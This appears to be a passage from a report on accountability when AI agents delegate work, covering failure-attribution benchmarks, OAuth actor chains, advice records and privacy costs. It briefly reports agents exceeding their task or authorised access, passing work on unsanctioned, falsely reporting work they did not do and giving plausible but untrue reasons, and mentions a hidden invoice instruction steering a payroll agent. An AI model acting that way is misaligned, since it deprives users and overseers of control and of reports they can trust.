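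But the system proves only simple statements, such as that a number is under a threshold. It does not cover a language model's reasoning, and the proof alone can't show that the number was accurate. Checking B's judgement, such as whether it chose a sensible route, still requires an expert or another capable model. Poorer users are likely to skip these checks, and requiring a minimum level of checking would raise the price of the service unless somebody subsidised it.

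### What Google and others have taken up

Google Cloud's guidance of August 2026 is the clearest sign of adoption. In it, Tomasev and Yadav reduce the paper to four principles for companies that build agents: verify delegated work, match the cost of the model to the task, protect sensitive data, and beware of the zone of indifference. They write that the DeepMind researchers "prove" how delegation involves intelligence, but "prove" is too strong a word for a paper without an experiment.

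The guidance doesn't cover bonds, firebreaks or liability. A customer who followed all four principles would probably have fewer failures, but would know no more about who pays for them. Google may have chosen the parts that engineers can use now. Liability terms belong in contracts, and a cloud provider has little commercial reason to recommend that customers demand more of those terms.

Researchers have used individual parts of the proposal. *DelegateEval* (2026), a method for evaluating agents that provide services to outsiders, draws on the rule about splitting work until it can be verified. Prakash independently wrote software for delegation contracts with budgets, deadlines and a limit on the number of handovers. The software doesn't yet enforce the handover limit, and a delegate that doesn't understand the contract carries on with the task anyway. Nobody appears to have tested the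 firebreak or the proposal as a whole.

The common protocols also lack fields for much of the necessary information. In February, Tomašev and colleagues found that A2A had no standard field for proof that a task was complete, and that MCP, which connects models to tools and data, could not restrict an agent to part of a tool. They suggested extensions to both. Chen and colleagues reported in November that A2A agents could sign the cards that describe their abilities, but that the protocol still had no fields to protect messages.

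AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, has the existing feature closest to a firebreak. It lets a person sign a mandate that caps what an agent may spend. The clinic could use one to stop its agent from paying more than $3,000 for a lorry, but the cap would not limit the loss if the lorry had no refrigeration.

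## Tracing a failure back through a chain of agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind propose making each agent responsible for the work it hands on, but applying that rule requires evidence of where the work went wrong. The clinic in the vaccine example can claim from its logistics agent's owner by showing that the delivery was spoiled. To claim from the next company, that owner then has to show that the lorry booking caused the loss. Researchers call finding the source of such a failure "failure attribution", and have tested how well language models can do it by reading logs of AI agents working together.

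### Which step counts as the failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it. It has 184 logs in which teams of agents failed to answer a question. Three experts divided up the logs and named one agent and one step as the cause of each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, discussed those until they all agreed, and then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

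The experts looked for the decisive error. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error.

Suppose an office assistant tells a payroll agent to calculate base pay and overtime but leaves out the night-shift supplement. The payroll agent follows the instruction, and a third agent, whose job is to compare the result with old payslips, approves it. Correcting either the instruction or the check would have prevented the error, so under the Who&When rule the instruction is the failing step because it came first.

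*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) would also trace the failure to the instruction. Under its rule for handovers, the recipient is at fault only if it departs from the instruction or adds an error of its own. But *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure to the point at which it became inevitable. Here that would be the third agent's approval, since the result was recoverable until that agent, which was responsible for checking it, missed the error.

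Both approaches are reasonable. An engineer will usually want to correct the earliest mistake, while a customer who paid for a check has good reason to blame the checker. If different companies ran the three agents, each would prefer the rule that put another company at fault, so they would need to agree on one in their contracts beforehand.

Even with an agreed rule, people disagree about particular logs. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA log, they named the same agent 66 per cent of the time and the same step 40 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that experts differed on the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. They argue that many failures have no single cause, because experts have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. Their benchmark therefore ranks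 steps by how many experts consider them faulty.

### How often models find it

In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5 per cent of the time, while the best method for identifying the step where the mistake occurred was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Identifying the agent is easier partly because there are fewer candidates. In the longer logs, a random guess would find the right agent 12 per cent of the time and the right step 4 per cent of the time. A model can also name the right agent while blaming it for the wrong mistake.

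Results have improved a lot since then. The best combined score on Who&When appears to come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which maps the earlier steps that each step took information from. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked a film in it, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent's step as the source of the failure, although the wrong number only appeared later.

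| Benchmark | Average steps per log | Source of the result | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 22 | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | 22 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 2026 | 7.5 | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA, 2026 | 156 | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The high scores on Who&When Pro are for 300 of its text logs and probably overstate how well the method would do in practice. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark's makers planted an error in a successful run and kept the log only if the run then failed. This makes the cause of the failure much more certain but can also leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the eight text systems, the recorded reasoning stops at the planted error, so a model could find the step without understanding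 the mistake.

The LongRCA failures arose naturally, and half the logs continue for 48 steps or more after the decisive error. Always naming the agent role that fails most often in each type of task would be right 40 per cent of the time, so 51 per cent is a modest improvement. The step score looks less poor when compared with how often the human annotators agreed with each other.

Long logs remain difficult even with better models. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and found the right step in 55 per cent of Who&When's short logs but 29 per cent of its long ones.

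A method that names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases can help an engineer decide where to look first, but its findings are weak evidence against a company. Such methods may be more reliable when applied to many failures together. All three methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested correctly identified which agent in one system most often made the decisive error. A buyer could use such a result to replace an unreliable delegate, even if it couldn't show who ruined a particular shipment.

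### Failures that users report

The benchmarks cover tasks with a known right answer, but users also complain when an agent finishes a task in a way they didn't want. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues studied such complaints in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 6,623 failures described in 4,367 of the posts. The researchers left out cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task.

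They sorted the failures into 23 categories by what the agent did. Regrouping the categories by where the trouble began gives this approximate split:

| Where it began | Main complaints | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The handover | The agent went beyond the task, acted without asking, or planned unwanted work | 16% |
| The work | It ran on without progress, ignored an instruction, or departed from the agreed plan | 60% |
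| What it told the user | It reported things it hadn't done, or sounded more certain than it should have | 24% |

The boundary between the first two rows is uncertain because a post contains only the user's account. An agent reported to have ignored an instruction may have received an ambiguous one.

One of the handover categories, "unsanctioned delegation", covers agents that pass work to other agents unnecessarily or give them more access than the user authorised. It accounts for only 42 of the 6,623 failures, but users can't complain about a handover they never saw. Participants in a survey of 73 experienced users rated it as relatively serious and hard to notice. How often a failure appeared on Reddit also did not correlate with how many participants had experienced it.

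Users' memories are not much help either. When the researchers asked 73 participants to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one that fitted the definition. Agents' reports are also unreliable, since false accounts of what the agent had done made up a tenth of the failures reported on Reddit. An investigator therefore needs a log that the agents did not write.

### What the log has to contain

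Chen, Wang and colleagues collected such logs with software that copied everything passing between the agents and their language models. For each step, they recorded which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced and how it used any tools. They also kept a description of the whole system, including each agent's instructions.

Many logs contain only what the agents produced. If a payroll agent's total omits the night-shift supplement, such a log can't show whether the agent dropped the supplement or was never given it. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures were impossible to attribute reliably for this reason. In their own benchmark, a model named the right step 30 per cent of the time with the full record, and 17 per cent without the inputs and the system description. Accuracy in naming the agent fell less, from 66 to 54 per cent.

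Rerunning the system also helped a little. A method that restarted the agents from a suspect step and tested a correction found the right step 33 per cent of the time.

### Naming each agent in an access token

A log from one company may stop where another company's agent takes over. Access tokens, which set what an agent may do, can help connect the two companies' logs. Many websites and apps issue these tokens under a standard called OAuth. An extension to it, RFC 8693, lets an agent exchange its token for a new one to use with the next service. The new token can name the person the agent is acting for in a field called "sub" (for subject) and the current agent in a field called "act" (for actor). Earlier agents appear in further "act" fields nested inside the first.

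Suppose a manager authorises an assistant, which passes the payroll to a payroll agent, which passes the bank transfers to a payment agent:

| Token used by | "sub" | "act" | Nested inside "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Manager | Assistant | Nobody |
| Payroll agent | Manager | Payroll agent | Assistant |
| Payment agent | Manager | Payment agent | Payroll agent, then assistant |

If a transfer goes to the wrong account, the bank can read the last token to see which agent acted, for whom, and which other agents passed the request along.

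A valid token shows that an authorisation server issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not prove that the manager wanted the payment agent to be involved. The manager may have approved the assistant once, months ago, and the server may have issued the later tokens under its own rules without further approval. A hidden instruction in an invoice could also have caused the payroll agent to request the transfer, and the token would look the same.

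The names of earlier agents are weaker evidence still. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that current standards treat these names as "informational only" and provide no cryptographic proof of the path through the agents. They propose an ordered record that would reveal tampering. A draft from the IETF (2026), the internet standards body, similarly describes RFC 8693 as lacking a standard way to preserve and check the path over several exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors by type, which matters to anyone looking for a person to hold accountable. All three documents are drafts that have not been adopted as standards.

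Other researchers have focused on the first handover, from the manager to the assistant. In a 2025 proposal for authenticated delegation, South and colleagues extend OAuth so that one credential identifies the person, another the agent, and a third specifies what the person allows the agent to do. This gives much better evidence that the manager authorised the assistant. To also cover the payment agent, the third credential would have to specify whether the assistant could pass work on, and to whom.

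The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage of work on the subject. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It invited comments until 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to prevent anyone from later denying what an agent did (NIST, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a 10 November conference talk on the feedback and next steps.

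### Recording the advice as well as the actions

Logs and tokens record actions. They can show that the office manager signed a contract with a payroll provider and that the provider underpaid nine people, but not why the manager chose that provider. Attestations and the register that EU banks must keep have the same limit.

A record of the advice would need different contents:

| What to record | In the payroll office | What it could settle |
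|---|---|---|
| The question asked | The manager's exact words and any files supplied | Whether the system knew about the night shift |
| The options considered | Each provider compared, and keeping payroll in-house | Whether it overlooked a better choice |
| The reasons given | Price, experience, customer reviews | Whether the manager received any warning |
| The model version | The model, its settings and its standing instructions | Whether an auditor can repeat the test |
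| Interests in the outcome | Any commission the seller earns from the provider | Whether the adviser's owner stood to gain |
| Who decided | The manager's name, the time, and any changes to the advice | Whether someone examined the recommendation |
| What happened afterwards | Nine underpaid employees in the second month | Whether the adviser's choices tend to fail |

The first row alone would settle one of the disputes in the original example, where the seller says the manager never mentioned a night shift.

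Someone should save the first six items before the result is known, in a form that nobody can edit later. Otherwise a manager whose provider has failed could add or remove a warning afterwards. The customer and the seller should each have a copy, since either may want to get rid of the record.

An adviser's record will always be incomplete, because when a manager rejects a recommended provider, nobody learns how that provider would have performed. The record covers only the advice that people followed, so it could look better than it should if managers reject the worst suggestions.

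### Cost and privacy

Saving every input can take far more space than saving every output, because an agent's input often includes everything that happened before. Suppose a run has 156 steps, each adding 500 tokens. The outputs total 78,000 tokens. But if each step's input repeats all the earlier outputs, the inputs total 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 155), or about 6 million. Storing each passage once and pointing back to it removes most of the repetition.

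Reading the logs also costs money. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compared methods on the LongRCA logs. With DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, checking one step at a time used an average of 950,000 tokens per log. The paper's own method selected the steps that contributed to the final result and replaced repeated text with references. It used an average of 22,400 tokens per log and found the right step more often, but it was right in only about a fifth of the logs, so it used about 103,000 tokens per correct answer.

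An advice record is much shorter than a full log, and an organisation needn't keep the same detail for every decision. For a request to reformat timesheets, the model version and the result would probably be enough. Choosing a payroll provider justifies recording all seven items.

Privacy is harder to deal with. A manager who asks whether software should replace two claims assessors may upload their error rates and sick leave, and the record would preserve both. A record of a tender could contain the losing bidders' prices. Removing such details protects people but may remove the facts that explain the advice. It is better to restrict who can open the full record, delete it after a set period, and give most readers a summary.

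Delegation chains have a similar problem, because a company may not want its customers to know who its subcontractors are. A June revision of the draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes versions with full and partial disclosure. Partial disclosure protects business relationships, but an investigator would then need another way to learn the missing names.

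Companies also know that opponents in a lawsuit may ask for these records, which gives them a reason to keep fewer unless a contract requires them.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The reasons an agent gives for its choices are the least reliable part of the record. A language model produces its explanation in the same way as the rest of its answer, and the explanation can be plausible without describing what determined the choice. In the supplier experiments, models sometimes said they chose a favoured retailer for its usual low prices, even though they had no price for the product.

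In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity can contain information about a failing step that is missing from its answers. They prompted small open models to name the failing step in Who&When logs, then trained a simple classifier to find it from the models' internal activity. For one Qwen model, the best of three prompting methods found the right step in 14 per cent of the short logs, compared with 48 per cent for the classifier.

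This is only indirect evidence about advice. The models were far smaller than those companies would use as advisers, and the classifier was trained on labelled examples, which may account for part of its advantage. But it shows that a model can contain relevant information that its answer leaves out.

An auditor can test the stated reason for a recommendation by changing the facts. If the system's stated reason for choosing the payroll provider was its low price, the auditor can raise that price above the competitors' and run the same question 20 times. If the system still recommends the provider nearly every time, price probably didn't decide the recommendation. The auditor can then look for the real cause by swapping names and positions, as in the audit of sourcing tools. These tests require the original question, the options and the same version of the model, so they become impossible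 once the seller withdraws that version.
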